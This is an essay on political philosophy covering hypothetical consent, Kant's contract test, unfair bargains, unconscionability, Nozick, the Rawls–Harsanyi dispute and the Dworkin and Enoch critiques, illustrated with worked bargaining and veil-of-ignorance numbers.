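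Kant could ask for so little agreement because, for him, people have a duty to live under law whether or not they agree. The contract is only a test of how legislators use their authority, not the source of that duty. Ronald Dworkin's later objection, that an imagined contract cannot bind anyone, is therefore less damaging to Kant than to someone who derives the duty to obey from the contract.

Kant's argument is also a partial answer to Simmons, who asks why a person should owe special obedience to one just state when there are others. People cannot avoid affecting those around them, and the state where they live is the one that settles their disputes. But this gives a state authority over its territory no matter how it acquired that territory, and Kant thought it could be dangerous to search history for the origins of a state's power. As with Hume's appeal to usefulness, a conqueror who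 keeps order has the same claim to authority as a founder whom everyone had accepted.

### Where Kant departs from Locke

Locke holds that a person becomes a subject by doing something, such as swearing allegiance or using a road. Kant instead requires the legislator to check each law against the idea of the contract, and the subject does not have to agree to anything. A follower of Locke would therefore ask what the benefits claimant had done to accept the office's authority, while a follower of Kant would ask whether the people who made the office's rules had considered what everyone could accept.

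Locke holds that a government has no authority over someone who has consented neither expressly nor tacitly, but for Kant the absence of an agreement shows nothing, because the contract was never an event. He criticises the French revolutionary leader Georges Danton for supposedly arguing that, because no contract exists, all rights and property under the existing constitution are void. In Kant's view, Danton treated the contract as a fact that constitutions need in order to be valid, when it is a principle for judging them.

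Locke and Kant differ most sharply on what people may do when a government breaks the contract. Locke argued that rulers who try to enslave their people or destroy their property put themselves at war with the people, who then owe them no obedience and may set up a new legislature. He thought the people themselves should judge whether this has happened. Kant thought subjects could complain in public but never rebel, even against a ruler who had violated the original contract and governed as a tyrant.

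### Is the test too permissive?

Christoph Horn (2025), in *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure*, argues that Kant's general will test is too vague to exclude many bad laws. He finds only four clear requirements in it. A law must leave individuals some freedom of choice, coordinate their choices by a general rule, restrict only outward actions, and have the form of a public, enforceable law. A law that gave men substantial privileges over women could meet all four. Horn also complains that Kant has no account of the goods people need in order to use their freedom, such as health, education and some wealth. Without one, he argues, Kant cannot explain why it is worse to censor public opinion than to close shops on Sundays.

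Kant's argument against a nobility is a good reply to the first example. Being born a woman is no more an act than being born a commoner, so it should not lower anyone's legal position either. Kant did not draw this conclusion, and he thought laws that gave husbands authority over their wives were not unjust. That looks like a mistake in applying his principles rather than a gap in them. But the reply relies on his principle of equality, and the idea of a possible agreement may not add anything to that principle. Perhaps a people could not agree to a nobility because a nobility is unjust, rather than the other way round.

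Some scholars would add content to the test by connecting it to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. Its best-known form requires each person to act only on a principle that she can also will as a universal law, and another requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. If Kant's theory of law depends on the categorical imperative, a legislator can draw on these requirements as well as asking what people could accept. The Stanford entry lists Paul Guyer among those who place Kant's theory of law within his wider moral theory, and Allen Wood among those who think it is independent.

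Horn defends a position between the two. He thinks the test for laws is a weakened version of the moral test. Both formally check whether a rule can hold for everyone it governs. The moral test applies to all rational beings at all times and requires acting from the right motive, while the legal test applies to one people in its own circumstances and requires only outward compliance. The legal test also allows laws that are valid for now but need improvement later. Horn thinks Kant lowered the standard because he was writing about coercive laws for imperfect people, from whom it would have been unrealistic to demand full morality.

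This explains why the test is permissive but does not answer Horn's complaint that it is too permissive. A law can allow for human weakness and still have to protect people's health or freedom to speak.

### The ruler as his own examiner

In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant writes that a monarch should govern by laws that a people of mature understanding would prescribe for itself, even though he does not ask for its consent. As Horn points out, only the monarch's conscience binds him to perform this thought experiment properly. A king who wants to favour his friends can easily persuade himself that a mature people would agree.

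Kant's remedy is what he calls freedom of the pen. Hobbes had claimed that a ruler can do his subjects no injustice, which Kant found terrifying. Subjects have rights that they cannot give up even if they want to, and they may judge for themselves whether the ruler has violated them. Since a ruler is neither all-knowing nor infallible, subjects must be free to publish their criticisms. Otherwise he will not learn of mistakes he would want to correct. In his essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant likewise calls for the freedom to make public use of one's reason in all matters. An army officer must obey his orders while on duty, but he may publish his objections.

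This remedy helps against ignorance but is much weaker against bad faith. Kant says the subject must be able to assume that his ruler means him no injustice, but a tyrant may already know what his critics would tell him. Kant also thought critics must stay respectful of and devoted to the existing constitution, and he gave them no way to make the ruler answer.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant adds a test of publicity: a policy that affects other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while it is kept secret. A benefits office could announce that it checks some claims for fraud without revealing every sign it looks for, but it could not announce that it had made its forms confusing so that fewer people would claim. Horn treats the publicity test as another version of the test of possible agreement, but he doubts that it works without free institutions. In a reign of terror,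 a government could announce an unjust law and nobody would dare to object. Kant also does not clearly say that rulers have to announce their policies in advance and wait for a response.

Kant's ideal of a republic, a state that separates the power to make laws from the power to carry them out, would do more to solve the problem. A monarch can govern in a republican way if he makes laws with the whole people's will in mind and leaves others to enforce them, but Kant thought elected representatives were best. A ruler who tests his own laws is therefore a temporary arrangement, though on Horn's reading it could last a long time, because Kant lets a monarch put off improvements as long as he accepts that they must come eventually. Citizens of a republic would also have a say in whether to go to war, a judgment Kant denied to the subjects in his war-tax example. He expected citizens to be cautious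 because they would have to fight the war and pay for it.

### Obedience to an unjust government

Kant's main argument against resistance is that nobody would have the authority to decide when it was justified. If the people and their ruler disagree about whether he has broken the contract, neither can judge their own case. They would need a higher ruler to decide, and then perhaps another above him. A constitution could not include a right to overthrow the government either, because it would then have to establish a second public power to protect the people against the first, and a third to settle disputes between those two powers.

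Kant also thought that people could act as one body only through their state. Once they have destroyed it, there are only factions, each trying to impose a constitution on the others. He argued that no constitution would be secure if everyone accepted that subjects may rebel when they think they have suffered enough. He thought the Swiss, the Dutch and the British had done wrong by rebelling, even though they had won admirable constitutions. If they had failed, later readers would have regarded the execution of their leaders as just punishment. He also doubted how much revolutions achieve. In the essay on enlightenment, he wrote that a revolution may end a despotism, but new prejudices will then control people as the old ones did.

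These arguments show that a legal procedure for resistance needs some further authority to run it, but not that resistance is always morally wrong. The ruler is also judging his own case, and Kant leaves the decision to him because he controls the enforcement of the law. But the people dispute whether he should still control it. Locke agreed that there might be no judge on earth between a people and its ruler, and concluded that the people would have to judge for themselves. Locke's view risks civil war, while Kant's leaves people unprotected from a tyrant who ignores what they write.

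Kant did not require obedience to every command, however. Horn quotes a passage from Kant's *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* in which Kant says people ought not to obey a human authority that commands something bad in itself. A soldier ordered to murder prisoners should refuse, but he may not join an uprising against the government that gave the order. Kant holds that nobody should do wrong on the state's behalf, and that subjects who suffer wrong at its hands may protest but not resist by force.

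### Who counts as part of the people?

Kant's legislator considers what a whole people could accept, but Kant did not let the whole people vote. Only active citizens could vote, and an active citizen had to be an adult man who was his own master, with property or a skill to live on. Kant thought a wig-maker qualified because he sold a product that belonged to him until the customer paid, while a barber did not because he only let others use his labour. Kant admitted that it was somewhat difficult to define what makes someone his own master.

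Kant did limit the effects of this exclusion. A great landowner has only one vote, like an artisan, and those who cannot vote have the same legal protection as those who can. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he adds that any passive citizen must be able to work his way up to active citizenship. That may help a barber who saves enough to open a wig shop, but not a woman, because Kant excluded women by nature rather than by occupation.

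A secret ballot is a better answer than denying servants the vote if, as a defender of Kant might say, they would otherwise vote as their masters told them to. The exclusions can also be separated from the contract, since the idea of a whole people's agreement does not require limiting who may vote. However, Kant tells the legislator to regard each subject as having consented "in so far as he can claim citizenship". If this leaves out servants and women, a law could pass the test even if no one had considered whether they could accept it. If it includes them, as his phrase "a whole people" suggests, they would have good reason to reject the voting rules that Kant defended.

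## Why does agreement not make terms fair, and what would?

Even if nobody can wrong himself by what he decides for himself, as Kant thought, one party to an agreement can take advantage of another. In *Justice* (2009), the American political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that an agreement never guarantees the fairness of its own terms, however freely people entered it. He thinks this is as true of constitutions as of private deals. The delegates in Philadelphia, and then the states, accepted the US Constitution of 1787, which allowed slavery. Enslaved people and women had no part in the convention, so someone could blame the injustice on their missing consent. Sandel grants that a more representative convention might have done better, but he doesn't think even a fully representative one would guarantee fair terms.

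### Autonomy and reciprocity

Sandel traces the moral force of contracts to two ideals. The first is autonomy, which makes a contract binding because people chose to take on its obligations. The second is reciprocity, which holds that people should repay those who benefit them.

He separates these ideals by varying an example in which a buyer orders a hundred lobsters from a fisherman for $1,000. If the buyer eats the lobsters and refuses to pay, the fisherman can point to both the agreement and the meal. If the buyer changes his mind when the lobsters arrive, he has had no benefit, but the fisherman has worked hard because he trusted the order. If the buyer cancels moments after ordering, the fisherman can point only to the agreement. Legal thinkers have long disagreed about whether that is enough to create a debt.

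Most real contracts fall short of one ideal or both. Sandel's most extreme case, taken from a newspaper, is that of an elderly widow in Chicago who signed a contract to pay $50,000 for the repair of a leaky toilet, with $25,000 due at once and the rest in instalments. When she went to withdraw the first payment, a bank teller asked what it was for and then called the police, who arrested the contractor for fraud.

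Someone who thinks consent is enough to make terms fair could reply that the widow never validly consented, because she did not know what plumbing costs. Sandel asks us to assume that she was of sound mind and not coerced, but her ignorance makes the case less clear than he suggests. Justice Harvard's *A Deal Is A Deal*, a set of discussion questions from Sandel's course, gives a better example. A pirate captain finds a shipwrecked man in the open sea and offers to rescue him if he agrees to be the ship's cabin boy forever. The terms are outrageous even though the man knows exactly what he is accepting and the captain makes no threat.

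Sandel thinks people sometimes have to keep even an unfair agreement, at least up to a point. A tenant who agreed to pay slightly too much rent should probably pay it until the lease ends, but few people would say the widow owed $50,000.

### A debt without an agreement

Hume had attacked Locke's social contract, and he later had to defend himself against a claim that did not rely on consent. He rented his house in Edinburgh to his friend James Boswell, who sublet it. According to Sandel, the subtenant hired a contractor to do repairs without consulting Hume, and the contractor sent Hume the bill. Hume refused to pay because he had not ordered the work. The contractor admitted this but said that the house had needed the repairs. Hume told the court that, by the same reasoning, the man could do whatever work he thought necessary on every house in Edinburgh and charge the owners, but the court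 ordered Hume to pay.

Hume could make this defence and still think people should obey governments because governments are useful, since he could say that letting tradesmen bill strangers is not a useful practice. The ruling seems to conflict with Simmons's view that a firm cannot bill someone who never asked for its services, however good they are, but Hume's contractor had a better claim than such a firm, because someone with a right to live in the house had ordered the work and Hume kept the improved building.

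Sandel accepts that people can abuse the idea that someone may owe a debt without having agreed to it. In New York in the 1980s and early 1990s, men with buckets washed the windscreens of cars at red lights, often without asking, and then wanted money. He also describes a repairman called Sam who came across him and some friends with a car that would not start. Sam said he charged fifty dollars an hour whether or not he succeeded, and began to look under the steering column before anyone had hired him. Sandel denied owing him anything, but thinks he would have owed the fifty dollars if Sam had fixed the car.

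That last claim goes a little too far. If Sam had fixed the car, Sandel would have owed him something, but reciprocity does not explain why he should owe the price Sam set. A fair payment would depend on what the repair was worth, what it cost Sam and what other mechanics charge. So even when people owe a debt they never agreed to, they need a standard of fairness to work out how much they owe.

### What can go wrong in a voluntary deal

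The shipwrecked man gets bad terms because his **fallback**, what he is left with if there is no agreement, is to drown, while the captain's is to sail on. In a milder case from the course questions, an employer offers a poor man a job at 50 cents an hour during a recession, and he accepts because he has no reasonable alternative. On Miller and Wertheimer's view of consent, the man's poverty does not invalidate his acceptance, since the employer did not cause the recession. But valid consent does not make the wage fair. If the man's work earns the factory ten dollars an hour, the employer keeps almost everything the two of them produce together, and he can do so only because the man is desperate.

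**Unequal knowledge** can have the same effect even when both parties have decent alternatives. Sandel's older son knew more about baseball cards than his younger brother and sometimes offered him trades such as two minor players for a star. Sandel made a rule that no trade was final until he had approved it. Adults usually have to look after themselves, and a dealer who has spent years learning to recognise old furniture does not have to teach each seller what she knows. The contractor, however, was profiting from the widow's ignorance rather than from his expertise.

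Deprivation can also shape **what people want**. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has changed to fit the options a person has. The standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that consent matters because people live better lives when they control the main decisions in them. But he thinks consent is sometimes suspect, because oppressed people may agree to their own oppression. One of his examples is a young woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need.

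Enoch distinguishes adaptive preferences from making the best of bad options. The woman may go hungry because she would otherwise lose her place among her relatives, though she would happily eat her share in a community that let her. Then her preferences are her own, and the problem is that her fallback is bad. Forbidding her choice without changing anything else would take away her best option. But she may instead be someone who would put the men first even if nobody expected it, because she has never known another way to live. In that case, better options alone might not help her, because she might not take them.

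Some adaptive preferences give us no reason to discount someone's consent. A teenager who discovers that she will never be a great composer may come to prefer philosophy, and nobody has wronged her. Enoch argues that people are less autonomous in acting on an adaptive preference when injustice has caused it. He draws only tentative conclusions about politics, partly because it is very hard for outsiders to know whether injustice caused a particular woman's preference. He also sees value in having the last word about one's own life, even for someone whose preferences were shaped by injustice.

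Finally, a deal can be unfair to **people who have no part in it**. *Nozick's Entitlement Theory of Justice* points out that we can assume people who trade voluntarily do not injure themselves, but they may still injure others. Two companies could agree on a price for dumping waste in a river that is fair to both of them but does nothing for the people downstream. The benefits office and its vendor may likewise have negotiated excellent terms for themselves while ignoring the claimants.

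### How fallbacks change a bargain

Numbers make the effect of fallbacks easier to see. Suppose a developer wants to train a diagnostic system on the medical records of a group of patients with a rare disease. If the two sides agree, the system will bring in £100,000 a year for them to divide. If they do not, the developer can still make £60,000 a year using an older archive, while the patients get nothing.

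The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. He measured gains in utility, or how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. If utility is linear, meaning each extra pound is worth as much as the one before, both sides gain the same amount. Agreement creates 40 more than the parties could get separately, so each adds 20 to its fallback, giving the developer 80 and the patients 20. The product of their gains is 20 × 20, or 400. With a 70 to 30 split, it would be only 10 × 30, or 300.

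Now suppose the developer's archive is less useful and would bring in only 20, while the patients could license their records to a university for 20. Agreement creates 60 more than the two fallbacks combined. Each side gains 30 over its fallback, so each receives 50 of the 100.

Both deals are voluntary, and only the fallbacks differ between them. The records, the system, the 100 and the two sides' bargaining skill are the same. In general, the developer's share is half of 100 plus half the difference between its fallback and the patients'. If the patients' fallback rose from 0 to 20 and the developer's stayed at 60, the developer would get 70. Each extra pound that a party can get elsewhere adds fifty pence to its share.

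The 80–20 deal is fair in one respect, because both sides gain equally from it. Whether it is fair overall depends on how each side got its fallback. The developer may have spent years building its archive honestly, or may have copied the records without permission. Even if the fallbacks were equal, an equal division would not always be fair. The patients might deserve more if they had done most of the work of collecting the records or needed the money for treatment.

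The calculation also leaves out two of the problems described above. Patients who have never received anything for their records may accept 5 and consider it generous. Because the disease may be inherited, the records could also reveal the risks of brothers and sisters outside the group. Neither the patients' satisfaction nor the size of the two shares would show whether the deal was fair to them.

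### What courts do about unfair contracts

Courts in many countries can refuse to enforce some grossly unfair contracts. In American law, the main doctrine for this is unconscionability, and most law students learn it from Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). In *The Other Walker Thomas*, Farr (2023) says that hundreds of thousands of American lawyers have probably read and discussed the case.

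Ora Lee Williams bought household goods from a store in Washington, DC, between 1957 and 1962. She paid by instalments under a printed contract, and the store kept ownership of each item until she had paid for it. An obscure clause divided every payment among all her unpaid items, in proportion to what she owed on each. If a customer owed $10 on a bed and $490 on a stereo, only $1 of a $50 payment would go towards the bed. Williams would therefore owe something on every item until she had paid for all of them, and if she missed a payment the store could take everything back.

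By April 1962, Williams had reduced her total debt to $164. The store then sold her a stereo for $514.95, although it knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. It had written that figure and the name of her social worker on the back of the contract. She soon defaulted, and the store tried to recover everything she had bought since December 1957. The goods in the case included beds, sheets, a washing machine, shower curtains and some toy guns. Another customer, William Thorne, had defaulted under the same kind of contract and appealed with her.

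Two lower courts ruled for the store. The second strongly condemned the store's conduct but thought it could not refuse enforcement without new legislation. The federal appeals court disagreed. Wright held that courts should not enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it. Unconscionability generally requires that one party had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favour the other. To decide whether a party had a meaningful choice, a court can consider gross inequality of bargaining power, the customer's education and whether the seller hid important terms in small print. Wright doubted that a person with little bargaining power and little knowledge of the terms had ever really consented to all of them.

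The court sent the cases back for the trial court to consider whether these contracts were unconscionable, because the lower courts had made no findings on the question. Judge John Danaher dissented. Williams seemed to him to have known exactly where she stood. He also warned that poor people often need credit, and that some shops will give it to them only at prices that protect the shop against the risk.

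Danaher's worry resembles Enoch's about the woman with bad options. If courts strike down the only credit terms that poor customers can get, and nobody offers them anything better, some of them will be worse off. This is a more persuasive defence of high prices than of the repossession clause, because a store can charge more for a risky loan without keeping a claim on a bed the customer has almost paid for. But courts cannot easily know which terms a lender needs to stay in business.

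Wright's test covers unequal fallbacks and unequal knowledge fairly well, but only in extreme cases. He adopted the view that terms must appear extreme by the standards and business practices of their time and place, so a harsh clause could pass the test if every store in a poor district used it. A court would almost certainly enforce the 80–20 deal over the medical records. The test also focuses on the two parties to a contract, so it does little to help the patients' relatives.

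### Nozick's defence of free exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, not on how much each person has. He held that people are entitled to what they acquire justly from nature or receive through a just transfer, so if they start with just holdings and exchange them without force or fraud, the result is just, however unequal.

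His best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Nozick asks readers to imagine starting with whatever distribution of wealth they think is fair. During the season, fans drop a quarter into a special box for Chamberlain each time they attend a home game. After a million of these payments he has an extra $250,000, and the distribution no longer matches the original one. But the fans willingly gave up money that was theirs to spend, so Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. He concludes that a government could preserve any favoured pattern only by continually interfering with people's choices.

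Nozick would not have defended the widow's contractor if the contractor committed fraud. But he thought that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. On that view, if the developer owns its archive legitimately, the patients cannot complain that the archive puts them in a weak position.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an unequal result proves a deal unfair. However, the Chamberlain example assumes a just starting point and does not show that anyone has one. Nozick accepted that past injustices require correction, and Hume's history of conquest and usurpation suggests that much needs correcting. Someone who relies on a fallback to get 80 must therefore be able to say where that fallback came from.

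The fans' consent also covers only the fans. If Chamberlain uses his money to buy most of the housing in a small town, people who never saw him play will have to bargain with him over rent, and so will their children. Nozick did give outsiders some protection, since he thought nobody may appropriate something if doing so leaves others worse off than if it had remained unowned. But that is a low standard in a modern economy, because the tenants could be much better off than people in an unowned wilderness and still have almost no choice of landlord.

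Limiting inequality also does not always require constant interference. A government can announce an income tax before the season begins and leave the fans to buy whatever tickets they like. Both the fans and Chamberlain would then know that the money he receives is taxable. Nozick would object that the tax takes what belongs to Chamberlain, but a theory of just holdings has to establish whether he owns all his earnings or only what remains after tax. The fans' willingness to pay does not settle that question.

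### Rawls's original position

If people met as they are to choose the rules of their society, stronger groups would bargain for rules that suited them. As Sandel's chapter *The Case for Equality* explains, even a compromise would probably reflect the greater power of some participants. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls therefore imagined a choice, which he called the original position, in which nobody could use such advantages because nobody would know whether they had them.

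The people in the imagined agreement choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and human society, but not their own class, race, sex, health, talents, religion or aims in life. A developer cannot hold out for 80 if she does not know she is a developer. Nobody can exploit secret knowledge or insist on a preference she does not know she has. They also have to consider the patients' relatives, because any of them might turn out to be one. Sandel regards this agreement as a purer form of contract than any real one, though philosophers dispute whether it can bind people who never made it.

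Rawls thought people in this position would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, and takes priority over increases in general welfare. The second includes the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Higher pay for doctors might be acceptable if it brought more medical care to poor rural areas, but not if it only produced more cosmetic surgeons in Beverly Hills.

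Rawls thought people behind the veil would not gamble on a feudal society in the hope of being king. They would not risk their whole lives this way unless they knew they loved risk, and the veil hides this from them. He also had an argument that does not depend on how people feel about risk. Nobody deserves to be born into a rich family, and Rawls thought nobody deserves her natural talents either. He concluded that social rules should let people's prospects depend on these things only if the arrangement also helps the less lucky.

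Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, including its constitution, economy and tax system. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* (2022) reports that nearly everyone used to think the principles did not apply to contract law or other private law, though this view has lost support. On the older view, Rawls would let the developer and the patients make their own deal but would change the taxes, property rights and public services that determine how each side would fare without a deal.

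### Which rule would people choose?

Suppose there are two possible laws about medical records. Under rule A, each person in the better position gets 80 and each person in the worse position gets 20. Under rule B, they get 50 and 45. The total for each pair is slightly lower under rule B, perhaps because the rule costs money to administer.

People behind the veil could choose the law whose worst position is best, which is the maximin principle. Or they could assume they are equally likely to end up in either position and choose the law with the higher expected utility. That calculation depends on how much additional money is worth. With linear utility, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, while with square-root utility it is worth less to a person who already has more.

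| Method | Rule A (80, 20) | Rule B (50, 45) | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Maximin | 20 | 45 | B |
| Equal odds, linear utility | 50 | 47.5 | A |
| Equal odds, square-root utility | 6.71 | 6.89 | B |

The veil and the laws are the same in all three cases. The results differ because of how people reason about risk or how much they value money. In the last row, the increase from 20 to 45 in the worse position is worth more than the increase from 50 to 80 in the better one.

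Maximin and square-root utility both favour rule B here, but for different reasons. Someone using equal odds and square-root utility would switch to rule A if its better position gave more than about 87 instead of 80. Someone using maximin would still choose rule B even if that position gave a million, because the worst position under rule A would still give 20.

The economist John Harsanyi thought this made maximin absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person who followed maximin would have to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash was. She also could not cross a street or drive over a bridge, since either could kill her.

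Rawls used the original position to reject utilitarianism, but Harsanyi had already used a very similar device in the 1950s to defend it. Harsanyi assumed that a person making a moral judgment would choose between societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them, and would maximise her expected utility. She would therefore prefer the society with the highest average utility.

### The dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi

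Some of Harsanyi's examples concern the difference principle itself. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer but could live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the patient with cancer, because he is worse off, though it would do far more good for the otherwise healthy patient. In another example, a very expensive treatment would slightly help one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would require denying some brilliant students any higher education.

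The antibiotic example is unfair to Rawls, who did not intend his principle to guide a doctor choosing between patients. The treatment example is harder to dismiss, because how a society pays for health care and education is part of its basic structure. Rawls could answer that the example is very unlike the choices real societies face. Harsanyi also quotes Rawls's warning that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, and replies that his own counterexamples target the most basic principle of Rawls's theory. He concedes that the two theories would probably lead to similar policies in most situations.

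They also disagreed about probabilities. Rawls objected to using them in the original position, where people have no evidence about who they will turn out to be. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using them, at least implicitly. Suppose you must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if he loses. If you take the first bet, you are acting as though he has at least an even chance of winning. Harsanyi thought that a person who follows maximin is similarly acting as though she is almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, and that she has no reason to believe this.

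This argument assumes that a choice always reveals how likely a person thinks each outcome is. Someone behind the veil might instead ask which rule she could justify to whoever does worst under it. She could accept that she has an even chance of being a developer and still think the patients have a stronger complaint about rule A than the developers have about rule B. Harsanyi replies that people who are not the worst-off would have a legitimate complaint if their ancestors had given the worst-off so much priority that others lost a life-saving drug or an education.

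Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about which moral ideals their set-ups should express, rather than about technical points of decision theory. Rawls wanted to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate people, so he left out probabilities. Harsanyi wanted to express an impersonal concern for everyone's utility, so he included them. If this is right, a mathematical proof about rational choice could not show which of them had described justice correctly. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but also describes adding up utility as only one of many possible rules. Another rule could give extra weight to people who are badly off without giving them absolute priority.

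The disagreement over utility also affects the numbers in the table. Economists often estimate a person's utility from the risks she will take. Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral importance. Harsanyi thought such choices show how much people care about things. For example, someone who will take large financial risks to go to university wants very badly to go. But a square-root curve could describe either a person who gets less benefit from each extra pound or one who dislikes risk. Only the diminishing benefit seems a good reason to choose rule B.

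Adaptive preferences make this harder. Harsanyi asks a person to imagine having someone else's tastes as well as her income and circumstances. This is sensible when planning meals for students, since what matters is whether they like fish. It is less sensible for Enoch's hungry woman, who may have learned to want very little. Judged by her own preferences, she might lose hardly anything under a rule that gives most of the food to men. Rawls's theory partly avoids the problem because it compares people's shares of things such as rights, income and opportunities, rather than their satisfaction.

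The number of people in each position matters too. The table gives the two positions equal odds, but Harsanyi's rule gives equal odds of being each person. If there are ten patients for every developer, a person behind his veil has ten chances in eleven of being a patient. With linear utility, rule A is then worth about 25 to her and rule B about 45, so she would choose rule B without any special concern for the worst-off. The method therefore helps large groups whom a rule treats badly, but it helps small ones much less. If patients were the minority, it would favour rule A even more strongly than it does at equal odds. Anyone who puts real people behind a veil, as researchers have done to study principles for AI, has to make these choices for them.

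Rawls also had to decide who would be behind the veil. According to Harsanyi, Rawls described the parties as "heads of families" who care about their own interests and those of their descendants. Such people would have reason to choose fair rules between households, but perhaps not within them. Whether they would protect the woman who goes hungry may depend on whether they think they could turn out to be her, and not just the head of her household.

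## Can an agreement that never happened justify imposing a rule?

Nobody has ever chosen rules from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. In *The Original Position* (1973), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed, for the sake of argument, that people behind the veil would choose Rawls's two principles, but he asked why that should matter to people who know who they are.

### Dworkin's objection

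A real contract gives a reason to enforce its terms beyond the reasons people had for making it. If a woman signs one because she has misjudged her own interests, Dworkin thinks her signature is still a strong reason to hold her to the terms. An imagined contract provides only the reasons people would have had for agreeing. Dworkin calls it "no contract at all" rather than a weaker kind of contract.

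In Stark's example, if she agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden and then doesn't pay, he has a right to the money. If he weeds it unasked and tells her that she would have agreed to pay $25, he has no such right, even if he is correct. Like Hume's contractor, he might have some claim to payment for the benefit he provided, but that claim would not depend on what she would have agreed to.

Dworkin also explains why imagined agreements can seem persuasive. Two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player says that his opponent would have agreed to abandon the hand if they had discussed the possibility before the game. In Dworkin's view, he is really arguing that abandoning it is so obviously fair that only someone with winning cards would object. If the winner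 could show that it was not fair, he would not also have to excuse breaking a promise, because he never made one.

Sometimes an imagined agreement does not even indicate a good argument for the rule. The winner might have accepted the rule only because he was desperate to play and would have agreed to anything, in which case he was lucky that nobody raised the matter.

Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin thinks the argument from the original position makes the same mistake, because it holds people who know their talents to a choice they would have made only behind the veil of ignorance, without that knowledge.

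A defender of Rawls could say that the two cases differ because the owner has every right to use what he knows about his painting, but nobody should use knowledge of her own talents to choose principles of justice. Dworkin replies that Rawls's parties choose cautious principles because caution is prudent for people who know so little, while some real people would do better under bolder principles. If the bolder principles are plainly unfair, we can reject them for that reason, without the veil of ignorance. If they are not plainly unfair, the veil also changes what people have an interest in choosing, and a talented person can ask why she should accept the result.

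Rawls anticipated a question like this. In a passage Dworkin quotes, he says the original position should interest us because we already accept the conditions it describes, or because philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept them. Dworkin agreed with this reading and argued that the conditions express a right to equal concern and respect. He therefore objected less to Rawls's principles than to the idea that an imagined agreement could support them.

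### The will and the reasons

In *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1987) writes that replacing actual consent with hypothetical consent shifts the focus from what a person has willed to the reasons she might have for willing one thing or another. Waldron finds both emphases among liberals. Rousseau stressed the will and insisted that the people should meet regularly to make their own laws rather than leave this to representatives. Kant and Rawls stressed reasons, so their theories did not require people to meet.

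Like Simmons, Waldron distinguishes permitting what someone else does from taking on an obligation. He thinks hypothetical consent cannot create obligations. A promise that someone would have made does not give her even a weak duty.

Waldron is more hopeful that hypothetical consent can give permission. When a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger to save her life, it matters whether the patient would have agreed. But nobody may use an unconscious man as a punching bag, or put his sleeping face in an advertisement for sleeping pills, even if he would have agreed to spar or to model. Waldron suggests that this is still less wrong than doing the same to a man who would have refused.

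Dworkin makes an exception for the surgeon too. He thinks the patient loses nothing by not being asked, because her will already favoured the transfusion when she received it. The surgeon's case is a poor model for government, since most citizens, like the benefits claimant, can answer for themselves.

Waldron nevertheless gives hypothetical consent a use that even a strict follower of Rousseau could accept. A society whose members never consented, but might have, is less unfree than one to which nobody could imagine consenting. Anyone who wants actual consent must first reform the second kind of society until people could imagine agreeing to it. Lewis (1989), in *On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent*, thinks hypothetical consent gives citizens little reason to obey but can require a sovereign to treat them as if they had consented. A sovereign who took this seriously would stop claiming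 that people had a duty to obey and would try to give them reasons to.

### The Transitivity Argument

Enoch, whose work on adaptive preferences came up in the previous section, has turned the complaint about reasons into a formal argument. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, calls it the Transitivity Argument. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. An act is permissible, or an authority legitimate, because the person concerned would have consented.
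2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the act is permissible, or the authority legitimate, because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Believers in hypothetical consent want to accept the first premise. The second is hard to deny, because theorists imagine a person as awake, informed or rational so that she will respond to what matters, and it would be odd if she then agreed for no reason.

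The third premise fails if "because" introduces an explanation in one place and a good reason in another. A patient might agree to a treatment because of a superstition, which would explain her agreement without giving anyone a good reason to treat her. But this objection has little force in politics. If a theorist claims that rational citizens would accept a state because life without one is violent, the violence is meant both to explain why they would accept it and to be a good reason for having one.

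A defender of hypothetical consent could make the weaker claim that it is only evidence that a rule is justified. Similarly, Christians who ask what Jesus would do may find the question a reliable guide without thinking that his doing something would make it right. Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can have this role, but most people who appeal to it want it to be more than evidence.

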